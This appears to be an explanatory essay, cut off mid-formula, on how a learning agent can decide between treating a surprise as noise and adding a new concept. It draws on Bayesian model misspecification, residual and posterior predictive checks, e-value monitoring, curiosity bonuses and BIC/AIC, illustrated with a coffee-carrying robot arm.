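# When an agent should add a new concept and when it should treat a surprise as noise

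## Four ways to explain a surprise

A learning agent, whether a person, a robot or a statistical program, predicts the world with a model. Any model can express only certain variables, categories and relations, which make up its ontology. When an observation surprises the agent, it can attribute the surprise to chance, adjust the numbers in its model, or expand the ontology by adding a variable, category or feature that the old one could not express. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed criteria for choosing among these responses. The choice affects what the agent does as well as what it predicts, because an agent can pursue or avoid only what its model can express.

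A case from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty. A household robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its model of what the owner might want has a few features, which are measurable aspects of the situation that it can weight: how efficient the motion is, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from a laptop. Suppose that, on trip after trip, the owner takes hold of the arm and pushes it somewhere that none of these features explains.

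The pushes may be noise, variation that the robot's model treats as unpredictable. If the owner stumbled, for example, the next push is as likely to go left as right, and over many trips the pushes average out. Another possibility is that a parameter is wrong. Suppose the robot has a variable for distance from the table but gives it too little weight, so the owner presses the cup down. Once the robot raises the weight, the next push should be weaker, and soon there should be none. A third possibility is that the world has changed. Suppose the owner began working at the table last week and now minds where the cup goes. The surprises then start at a definite date, the next push resembles the others since that date, and the old variables fit well again once the robot drops its older data.

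The model may also lack a concept. Suppose the owner wants the cup upright, but the robot has no variable for tilt. Whatever weights the robot tries, the owner will still push it when the cup tips, but not when the cup is level.

A single push does little to distinguish these explanations. As Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, people usually treat an outlier as bad data, but it can equally come from a component that the model leaves out. The problem also arises outside robotics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an observer can estimate a coin's bias well enough from repeated tosses, until someone swaps the coin or a new rule allows a toss to count as "invalid", an outcome that the observer's model did not include.

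### Probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses

Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to competing explanations, but only to those that someone has specified in advance. A hypothesis is one complete way the world might be, as far as the model can express it. The robot's ontology has three features. If each can have a weight of zero, low or high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses about what the owner wants. These 27 make up the hypothesis space, and none of them includes tilt.

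Before any evidence comes in, the agent divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses, and each share is that hypothesis's prior. Take just two. Under T the owner wants the cup near the table, under L away from the laptop, and each has a prior of 0.5. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what the agent then observes. Say a downward push has probability 0.6 under T and 0.2 under L. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

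P(T | push) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

So T has a posterior of 0.75 and L has 0.25. The denominator, 0.4, is the probability that the model as a whole assigned to the push. The push's surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.3 bits. An observation with a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the model has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Jewson calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the distribution that produced the data. The robot's model is misspecified if the owner pushes sideways on nine trips in ten but every hypothesis in the space puts the chance at 1 or 2 per cent. This is worse than an ordinary wrong parameter, because when the right value is in the space, enough data will normally lead the agent to it.

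### What counts as noise depends on the model

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is unpredictability that more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

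The division becomes less clear when the ontology itself can change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The robot could be in the same position. Suppose the owner pushes on half of all trips, with no pattern that the robot's three features can pick up. Each trip then carries 1 bit of surprisal, like a fair coin flip. Now suppose the owner pushes only when the cup is full, and always does so then. If the model gains a variable for fullness, the surprisal drops to zero once the robot has learned the rule. But the robot must learn more from the same data, which is why Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect a larger feature space to raise epistemic uncertainty while lowering aleatoric uncertainty.

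Not every residual, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened, points to a missing concept. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is random only for an observer who does not track the die's motion in detail, but warns that this reasoning does not extend to fundamental physics, where the theory itself contains randomness. Researchers also disagree about what to call the error that remains when a model class is too limited. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), one school counts it as irreducible, since no amount of data removes it within that class, and another as reducible, since a better class would. An agent that investigates only what it considers reducible would ignore this error under the first definition and investigate it under the second.

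Even when an agent has the right variables, more data may not help if it comes from the wrong situations. Suppose the robot can represent fullness but has only ever carried empty cups. Another thousand empty cups won't show it how the owner wants it to treat a full one, but a single full cup may. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for a minimal model with two situations. Uncertainty about the second situation stays at one bit however many observations come from the first, and falls to zero after one observation from the second. A surprise that persists through a lot of further data is therefore not necessarily noise, because the data may have come from the wrong situations.

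### Why updating cannot report that every hypothesis is wrong

Posterior probabilities always sum to one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe belief in this framework as a fixed unit of mass, so raising the probability of one hypothesis lowers the others by the same total amount. When the evidence counts against all the hypotheses, the mass still collects on whichever fits least badly.

Two hypotheses, A and B, have equal priors. Under A the owner pushes the arm sideways on 2 per cent of trips, and under B on 1 per cent. The owner then pushes it sideways on all of the next ten trips.

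| Hypothesis | Chance of a sideways push on each trip | Probability of ten pushes in ten trips | Surprisal | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 56 bits | 0.999 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 66 bits | 0.001 |
| Outside the space | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.5 bits | none |

The robot ends up 99.9 per cent sure of a hypothesis under which its observations were almost impossible. Bayes' rule has worked correctly, because it compares A with B, and A is a thousand times better.

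Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general form. After n observations the posterior of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) × exp(−n (d(θ) − d*))

where p(θ) is its prior, d(θ) is the average extra surprisal per observation from using θ in place of the true distribution (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and d* is the smallest value of d anywhere in the space. If the true rate of sideways pushes is 0.9, A misses by about 4.6 bits a trip and B by 5.5. Only the gap of 0.9 bits enters the posterior. Had A missed by 0.1 bits and B by 1.0, the probabilities would have shifted at the same average speed. The one quantity that would expose the misspecification, d* itself, cancels out.

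As Jewson stresses, the effect of a bad prior fades as observations accumulate, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. The posterior settles on the closest available parameter, unless two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, in which case it can swing between them forever. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that estimates of hidden variables and causal structure can also fail when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. The agent cannot detect the problem from its own beliefs because, as Gelman and Shalizi observe, it starts out certain that it will converge on the truth and gives probability zero to the data on which it would not.

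One fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with a prior of perhaps 1 per cent, but someone has to decide how probable a sideways push is if the truth is something nobody has thought of. If they choose one in four, the catch-all gets almost all of the posterior after the ten trips, and if they choose one in a thousand, it gets almost none, even though the owner's behaviour is the same. Gelman and Shalizi reject the idea that adding such a hypothesis is a small technical fix.

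The problem shows up when we compare the observed surprisal with the amount expected under A, which Bayes' rule never does. If A were true, ten trips should have produced about 1.4 bits of surprisal on average, but they produced 56. Gelman and Shalizi want scientists to go beyond the posterior and make similar checks of the model against the data, using tests that need no rival hypothesis. They note that statistical models usually include the assumption that whatever they leave unexplained has no pattern, and that this assumption can turn out to be false.

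### The two errors

An agent acquires a false concept when it adds a variable to explain a surprise that came only from noise, a wrong parameter or a change in the world. The harm to its predictions is easy to overlook because the new variable improves the fit to past data. Laird (1993), in *Weighing Hypotheses*, describes a program that looks for the rule behind a sequence of integers. A difference equation of order n can account for any n + 1 integers, so a program that adopts a more complex rule after every misfit will always match the past but may fail to predict the next integer. Laird calls this memorization. A false concept also produces unwanted behaviour. For example, a robot that attributes one stumble to a dislike of cups near the window will start taking detours.

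The opposite failure is to miss a concept, so that the agent keeps its old ontology when the world contains something that ontology cannot express. In the example above, the robot keeps using 4.6 unnecessary bits on every trip. Misinterpreting the pushes can be worse than ignoring them. When people in the demonstrations by Bobu and colleagues pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a standard learning method treated the pushes as evidence about distance from the table, the closest concept in its ontology. It learned weights that corresponded to nothing the person wanted, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Treating the pushes as noise would have prevented both problems, but the coffee would still have spilled.

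*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a harder case, in which a farming agent's barley comes up deformed. The cause is a fungus, which the agent has no concept of, and the remedy is a fungicide, which isn't on its list of possible actions. Planting more barley is unlikely to reveal either, so a neighbour has to explain. The paper's learning agent follows rules that guard against both missing a concept it needs and adding one it doesn't. Its model must be able to represent everything the evidence shows to be possible, however rare, but it should draw only the distinctions the evidence justifies and change its hypothesis space as little as it can.

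Whether it is worse to add a useless feature or to leave out a useful one depends on the stakes. A useless feature does the most harm while data are scarce, and later observations can push its weight back towards zero. They can't correct for a missing feature in the same way, because it has no weight to adjust.

### Could a large enough prior make expansion unnecessary?

Perhaps the trouble arises only because the agent starts with too small a space of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, to start with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis H gets a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simpler hypotheses start with more probability, and no computable hypothesis starts with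 zero. Such an agent never has to add a computable hypothesis, so when it seems to discover a concept, it is only shifting probability among hypotheses it already had.

In the cup example, suppose the hypothesis with the 90 per cent rate of sideways pushes needs a program 20 bits longer than A's, so it starts about a million times less probable than A. Each sideways push favours it over A by a factor of 45, or 5.5 bits, so it overtakes A on the fourth trip without anyone having to make a decision about expansion.

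Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian agent's total surprisal can exceed that of any hypothesis in its space by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior. For a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the agent runs. This bound applies only to predictions. The known results about good actions also require the true environment to be in the hypothesis space.

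Rathmanner and Hutter concede that no machine can compute the full prior and that practical approximations will consider only a subset of the hypotheses. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the approximations lose much of what made the ideal attractive, since different ones need not converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable prior also rules out some computable hypothesis from the start. Given any such prior, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the prior never gives its next bit a probability above one half, so the probability of the whole sequence shrinks to zero.

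Agents that live inside the world they model face a tighter limit. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone all of them. They allow that such an agent might hold the correct laws and starting conditions but still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent simulated inside a computationally universal environment is limited by its capacity, whatever its size. They also propose an objective that rewards learning new predictions, under which an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

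Unlimited computing power would not entirely remove the problem. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, uses a universal prior to choose its actions and is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis space. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI uses such a prior to predict its own actions along with its observations, the history it has to predict comes from a process outside that space. A real robot, with far less computing power, can hold a few thousand hypotheses from the universal collection and still needs a rule for when to look for another.

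## Testing whether prediction errors have a pattern

An agent that cannot list every hypothesis can still check its prediction errors for a pattern. If its model is right and only noise remains, nothing it knows before a trip should help it predict the error for that trip. When the model lacks a concept, the errors usually do have a pattern. They may be mostly in one direction, be similar to other errors from around the same time, or vary with the situation.

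### Residual checks

The size of a single error is a poor guide to whether the robot needs a new concept. Suppose the robot predicts how hard the owner will push on each trip and divides each prediction error by the standard deviation its model expects. If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, an error is more than three standard deviations from zero with probability 0.0027. Over 1,000 trips, chance alone should produce about 2.7 such errors, and a robot that added a variable for each would keep acquiring false concepts.

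A batch of 100 residuals can average 0.3 even though none of them is remarkable on its own. If the residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so 0.3 is three standard errors from zero. A correct model would produce an average that far from zero in about one of every 370 batches.

A constant bias often means only that a parameter is wrong. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each residual and an earlier one, suggests that something the model ignores persists from trip to trip. The Ljung–Box test combines the correlations r₁, r₂, … at several time lags into one number:

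Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

With n = 100 residuals and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring residuals, the Ljung-Box statistic Q for a single lag is about 9.3. Independent residuals would give a value at least that large in about 2 of every 1,000 batches.

Residuals can also depend on context. Suppose the cup is full on 50 of 100 trips, and the residuals average +0.4 with full cups and −0.4 with empty ones. The overall average is zero, so a check for bias would miss the pattern. But the two group averages differ by 0.8, which is four times the standard error of 0.2.

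The robot can make this comparison only if it recorded which cups were full. Without that record, the pattern may still show up as autocorrelation in the residuals, for instance if the owner drinks coffee all morning and none in the afternoon. But if full and empty cups come in random order, the residuals look like noise with a variance of 1.16 instead of the predicted 1. Over 100 trips, that difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so finding no pattern in the residuals is weak evidence that the ontology is complete.

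A robot with many recorded variables has the opposite problem, because some of them will match the residuals by luck. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the example of 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, which have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if no effect is real. In the review's simulations, three of the 20 effects were real. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests cut the chance of any false positive from 58 to 4 per cent, but also cut the average number of real effects found from 2.4 to 1.3.

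In a large s, even a small average error can be statistically significant. If residuals have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 0.03 across 10,000 of them is three standard errors from zero. Gelman and Shalizi accept that any model will show a flaw given enough data. They test to learn how a model fails and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they care about.

In their own example, they used income and state to predict whether American survey respondents would vote Republican. Their model gave each state its own baseline but used the same income slope everywhere. When they plotted the fitted curves against the survey averages, the errors had a pattern, because the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They then gave each state its own slope, which the old model could not express, without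 calculating the probability that either model was true.

### Posterior predictive checks

For a complicated model, nobody may know in advance what its residuals should look like. A posterior predictive check uses simulation to find out. Gelman and Shalizi, who follow work by the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin in the 1980s, fit the model to the data y, simulate new data sets y_rep from the fitted model, and ask whether the real data resemble them. The simulated data follow the distribution

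p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

which averages the model's predictions over the posterior for its parameters θ. The statistician picks a summary of the data, T, and calculates how often T(y_rep) is at least as extreme as T(y). This proportion is the posterior predictive p-value.

Suppose the robot's model contains only a fixed chance θ that the owner pushes on any trip, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The owner pushes on each of the first ten trips and on none of the next ten. To check the model, the robot draws a value of θ from its posterior, uses it to simulate 20 trips, counts the switches between pushing and not pushing, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated records average about nine switches. The real record has one, and only about 5 in 10,000 simulated records have one or fewer. The trips are clearly not independent draws with a fixed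 chance, but the check does not show whether the owner's wishes changed or the first ten cups were full.

The result depends heavily on the choice of T. If the robot had counted pushes instead of switches, it would have found nothing wrong, because 44 per cent of simulated records contain more than the ten pushes it observed. The robot had already fitted θ to the number of pushes, so this check was very unlikely to reveal a problem, whatever the owner did.

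### The objection that these checks use the data twice

*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes a general problem with posterior predictive checks, which is that they use the data twice, once to build the distribution of simulated data and again to compare the real data with it. If a model is true, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster in the middle. A threshold of 0.05 therefore catches fewer faults than it should.

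Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Comment* (2007), part of an exchange in the journal *Statistical Science*, agrees that the p-values are a concern but argues that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely. Computing a posterior and then reporting its peak also uses the data twice in a technical sense, but does no harm. *Rejoinder* (2008), from the same exchange, defends a cruder check that simulates from a single best estimate of the parameters. This check both uses the data twice and ignores uncertainty about the parameters, but the two mistakes push the p-values in opposite directions, so they end up closer to uniform.

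Gelman and Shalizi reply that a posterior predictive p-value is a legitimate probability within the model, and that both sides agree on the need for checks that don't require a rival hypothesis. In practice, Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) counters that the same distortion makes the graphs hard to interpret. An agent looking for missing concepts can therefore usually still treat a tiny posterior predictive p-value as good evidence of misfit, but a middling one is only weak evidence that the model fits.

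The obvious fix is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it against the rest. This makes misspecification somewhat harder to detect, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes, because the model learns from fewer observations. An agent that makes predictions over time gets new data to check them against anyway, as long as it records each prediction before seeing the outcome.

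Laird built this into a method for judging hypotheses one observation at a time. The method scores each hypothesis only on data that arrive after the learner adopts it. If a hypothesis has made r errors in predicting n bits, its estimated chance of predicting the next bit correctly is (n − r + 1)/(n + 2). A hypothesis that has predicted all four of four bits correctly therefore has an estimated chance of 5/6. With so few bits, though, Laird can conclude at 95 per cent confidence only that the hypothesis errs on fewer than 45 per cent of bits.

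### Why continual checking produces false alarms

An agent that tests its model after every observation has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that someone who can keep collecting data indefinitely, and who stops the first time a p-value falls below a fixed threshold, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s. One of them, Francis Anscombe, called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

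Repeated testing produces many false positives, even over a limited period. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports 20,000 simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. An analyst who tested the results after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000, found a "significant" benefit or harm at some point in 37.6 per cent of the trials. A single test at the end found one in 5.1 per cent. Medical researchers who want to look early set stricter thresholds for a planned series of looks, but this method does not suit a household robot, which has no planned last trip.

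### E-values and betting against the current model

The e-value is a better tool for continual checking. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines it as a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain the idea as a bet in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and, before each observation, buys tickets whose payout depends on what happens next. If the current model is true, a ticket that costs 1 unit returns no more than 1 unit on average. The sceptic reinvests everything each time, so the payouts multiply. Turning 1 unit into 100 at odds that would be fair under the model is evidence that the model is wrong.

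The guarantee against false alarms comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the model is true, then

P(the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the sceptic quits on reaching 100 units. No rule for quitting can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the sceptic's expected final wealth is at most 1. The chance of reaching 100 is therefore at most 1 in 100, since a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, which is that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

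Suppose the robot suspects that its residuals average 0.3 instead of 0. Its best bet is the likelihood ratio, the probability of each residual under the suspected shift divided by its probability under the current model. A residual x then multiplies its wealth by

exp(0.3x − 0.045)

If the shift is real, x averages 0.3, so the natural logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045 per observation. A 100-to-1 alarm requires the logarithm to grow by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 4.6/0.045 ≈ 102 observations on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 70. If there is no shift, the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 1 in 100, however often the robot checks.

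A poorly chosen bet can fail to detect a real shift. If the true shift is 0.1, a robot betting on 0.3 loses an average of 0.015 nats per observation, and if the shift is −0.3, it loses 0.135. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the sceptic either divide the stake among several alternatives or estimate the shift from past observations and bet on the estimate. Splitting the stake equally between +0.3 and −0.3 reduces wealth by at most a factor of two compared with staking everything on the better of the two, which means about 15 more observations are needed. The reduction is larger when the stake is spread over many possible patterns. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as a choice between sensitivity and breadth. It uses the betting framework so that monitors can change their bets as they learn which shifts are likely.

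Before an agent concludes that its model is missing a concept, it needs to rule out every parameter setting in that model. Otherwise, the alarm might mean only that a parameter value is wrong. Ramdas and colleagues do this by running a separate betting game against each setting with the same observations and reporting the smallest fortune. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) applies the same standard to models that permit a set of distributions, requiring the limit on false alarms to hold for every process consistent with the model.

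The robot in the earlier example has only two hypotheses, which put the chance of a sideways push at 2 and 1 per cent. A sceptic can bet against each hypothesis by spreading the stake evenly over all push rates from 0 to 1. Two sideways pushes in a row have a probability of 1/3 under this bet and 0.0004 under the 2 per cent hypothesis, so the sceptic's wealth grows 833-fold against that hypothesis, and by more against the 1 per cent hypothesis. A 100-to-1 alarm therefore goes off on the second trip, whereas Bayes' rule would make the robot increasingly sure of the better of two bad hypotheses.

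The bet still has to be chosen, as did the likelihood for "none of the above". Here, though, a bad choice can delay or prevent detection but cannot raise the rate of false alarms. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give the data, and it is itself an e-value when the current model has no free parameters. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025) show in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* that with free parameters this holds only for a particular choice of prior on the current model.

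Tests that allow looking at the data at any time are slower to detect real effects. In the reading-app simulations, e-value monitoring kept false alarms near 2 per cent. When the app had a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, monitoring detected it in 21 per cent of trials by 200 pupils per group and in 92 per cent by 1,000. A test planned for exactly 200 pupils per group detected it in 52 per cent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to recover some power by committing to a last observation and lowering the alarm threshold, but false alarms may no longer be controlled if monitoring continues past that point.

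Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tested an e-value monitor on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the streams. Four of the seven standard detectors tested for comparison raised one in more than 90 per cent at their default settings. ADWIN, another of the seven, raised fewer false alarms than Farran's monitor and detected changes faster, but its guarantee does not cover an unlimited stream.

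Farran's monitor needed an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change that affected every input, but 1,919 when the change began in a few regions and spread. This delay is a serious weakness for finding missing concepts, because a missing concept may matter only in certain situations, such as when the cup is full. The monitor also tests for changes in the pattern of errors, so it is not designed to detect a concept the model has lacked from the start.

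### Active tests

An agent that can act can test for a pattern instead of waiting for one to emerge. The robot can repeat the trip that surprised it, keeping the route, the cup and the time of day the same. If the push happened because the owner stumbled, it should rarely recur.

It can also vary one factor. Suppose it carries 20 full cups and 20 empty ones in random order, and the owner pushes during 18 of the trips with full cups and 2 of the trips with empty ones. If fullness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. The random order matters because if all the full cups had come first, a change in the owner's wishes halfway through would have produced the same result.

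When the robot does not know which factor to vary, it can keep studying the situation and check whether its predictions improve. If they do, some of the unpredictability came from what the robot had not yet learned. Researchers in artificial curiosity have tested this idea extensively, because curious agents have to decide which surprises are worth studying.

### The noisy TV problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If the only reward lies at the end of a maze, the agent may never find it. Programmers therefore add a bonus for curiosity, which in the original version was the agent's prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had recognized by 1991 that prediction error never disappears in a random environment,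 so the agent keeps earning the bonus there. He proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time instead.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found it, while agents rewarded for surprisal usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training. Even a perfect model cannot predict the next channel, so changing channels keeps giving the agent a bonus equal to the average surprisal of a random draw.

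Novelty bonuses can cause similar trouble. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared a novelty-seeking agent with a goal-directed one in a grid that included a noisy room. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the goal-directed agent. The noise had a milder effect on the main task, reducing the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by about 11 per cent and the goal-directed agent's by 8 per cent.

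Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revived the idea of rewarding progress. Their agent updates its predictive model at regular intervals, and a second network learns how large the previous version's errors tended to be in each situation. The bonus is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Updating doesn't make a random channel easier to predict, so the bonus there goes to zero. In a test with images of handwritten digits, one digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one. The bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, which tries to estimate the noise and subtract it, took about 400 steps and gave a larger bonus for the random images in the meantime.

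Hou and colleagues also tested their agent on a simulated car with no rewards nearby. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows what share of the 100 possible combinations of position and speed the agents visited.

| Source of the curiosity bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
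| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but without noise it explored less than either alternative. An agent that waits for evidence of learning explores less than it could when most surprises are learnable.

Burda and colleagues point out that a model class that is too poor, or a view of the world that is too limited, can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness. Tracking learning progress gets the agent out of the trap by making it lose interest, whether or not there was something to learn. This is a problem for an agent with an incomplete ontology. For example, if the owner pushes only when the cup is full, a robot with no variable for fullness predicts no better after study than before. Its measured progress is zero, just as it would be in front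 of the television. The robot can tell the two cases apart only by adding a variable for fullness and finding that surprisal starts to fall.

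## Weighing a larger model against a smaller one

A failed check shows that the robot's model is wrong somewhere, but not that adding a variable for fullness would fix it. Tilt or time of day might have produced the same errors. A drop in surprisal on past trips after adding the variable isn't enough to justify it either, since even a useless variable almost always improves the fit a little. The robot needs to know how large an improvement justifies keeping the variable.

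### The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

The Bayesian approach is to ask how probable each model made the data before anyone fitted its parameters. This is the marginal likelihood, which averages over the parameters θ of a model M according to their prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Multiplying the prior odds of two models by their Bayes factor, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, gives their posterior odds.

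Two models can be compared on a record of ten trips, each with or without a push. The smaller model fixes the chance of a push at one half, so it gives every possible record the same probability, 1 in 1,024. The larger model allows any chance from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. It gives a particular record with nine pushes a probability of 1 in 110, which favours the larger model by 9.3 to 1. It gives a particular record with five pushes a probability of only 1 in 2,772, which favours the smaller model by 2.7 to 1, even though the larger model also allows a chance of one half. Each model's probabilities for the 1,024 records must add up to 1, so the larger model can assign more probability to lopsided records only by assigning less to balanced ones.

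Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues give a historical example in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). Early in the twentieth century, astronomers explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law. General relativity allowed few other orbits for Mercury, so it gave the observed one a much higher probability than the other explanations did.

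When the posterior has a single narrow peak, the marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by an Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If a parameter could have been anywhere between 0 and 1 and the data narrow it to a range of 0.1, its Occam factor is 0.1, so adding it raises the marginal likelihood only if it makes the best-fit likelihood more than about ten times higher.

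### BIC and AIC

The integral is usually too hard to calculate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates its logarithm for a model with k parameters and n observations:

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | θ̂, M) − (k/2) log n

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter value and the logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Drton and Plummer (2013) outline the derivation in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. With plenty of data, only parameter values near θ̂ contribute much to the integral. There the prior is nearly constant and the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic, so the likelihood has the shape of a normal curve. Its width in each direction shrinks as 1/√n, so with k parameters the volume under the curve shrinks as n^(−k/2). The logarithm of that factor is the penalty. BIC omits the terms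 that do not grow with n, including the prior.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) instead aims to estimate how well the fitted model will predict new data. Fitting a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of past data by half a nat on average and lowers that of an equally large new sample by about the same amount. AIC therefore subtracts one nat per parameter from the log-likelihood of the past data, regardless of sample size. BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than this when there are eight or more observations.

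A useless variable will improve the fit by more than AIC's penalty about 16 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data. It will exceed BIC's penalty about 3 per cent of the time with 100 observations and 0.2 per cent with 10,000. Drton and Plummer explain that BIC is consistent for a wide range of problems, meaning that its chance of picking the smallest true model tends to one as the data grow. But BIC needs more data than AIC to accept a variable with a small but real effect, which might already improve predictions. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a later method, the switch distribution, that comes close to combining the advantages of both.

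### A worked example

Suppose the robot predicts on each of 100 trips whether the owner will push, and gets 20 of them wrong. The cup was empty on 50 trips, with 4 errors, and full on the other 50, with 16 errors. The smaller model has a single error rate, which fits best at 0.20. The larger one has separate rates for empty and full cups, which fit best at 0.08 and 0.32. Their log-likelihoods are

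smaller: 20 ln 0.20 + 80 ln 0.80 = −50.04

larger: 4 ln 0.08 + 46 ln 0.92 + 16 ln 0.32 + 34 ln 0.68 = −45.28

Adding the variable raises the log-likelihood by 4.8 nats. BIC subtracts ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats for the extra parameter, which leaves 2.5 nats in favor of the larger model, or odds of about 12 to 1. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the exact Bayes factor is 18 to 1.

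With a fifth of the data, the robot might see one error in ten trips with an empty cup and three in ten with a full one. The error rates are much the same as before, but the larger model improves the log-likelihood by only 0.65 nats, less than the BIC penalty of ½ ln 20 = 1.5 nats. BIC now favours the smaller model by 2.3 to 1, and the exact Bayes factor favours it by 1.4 to 1. AIC, with a penalty of 1 nat, selects the same model as BIC in both cases.

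These sums assume that someone proposed fullness before looking at the data. If the robot tried 100 variables and kept the best, it has to pay for the search. Grünwald and Roos give the general rule, which is to choose the model that minimises

−log π(M) − log p(D | M)

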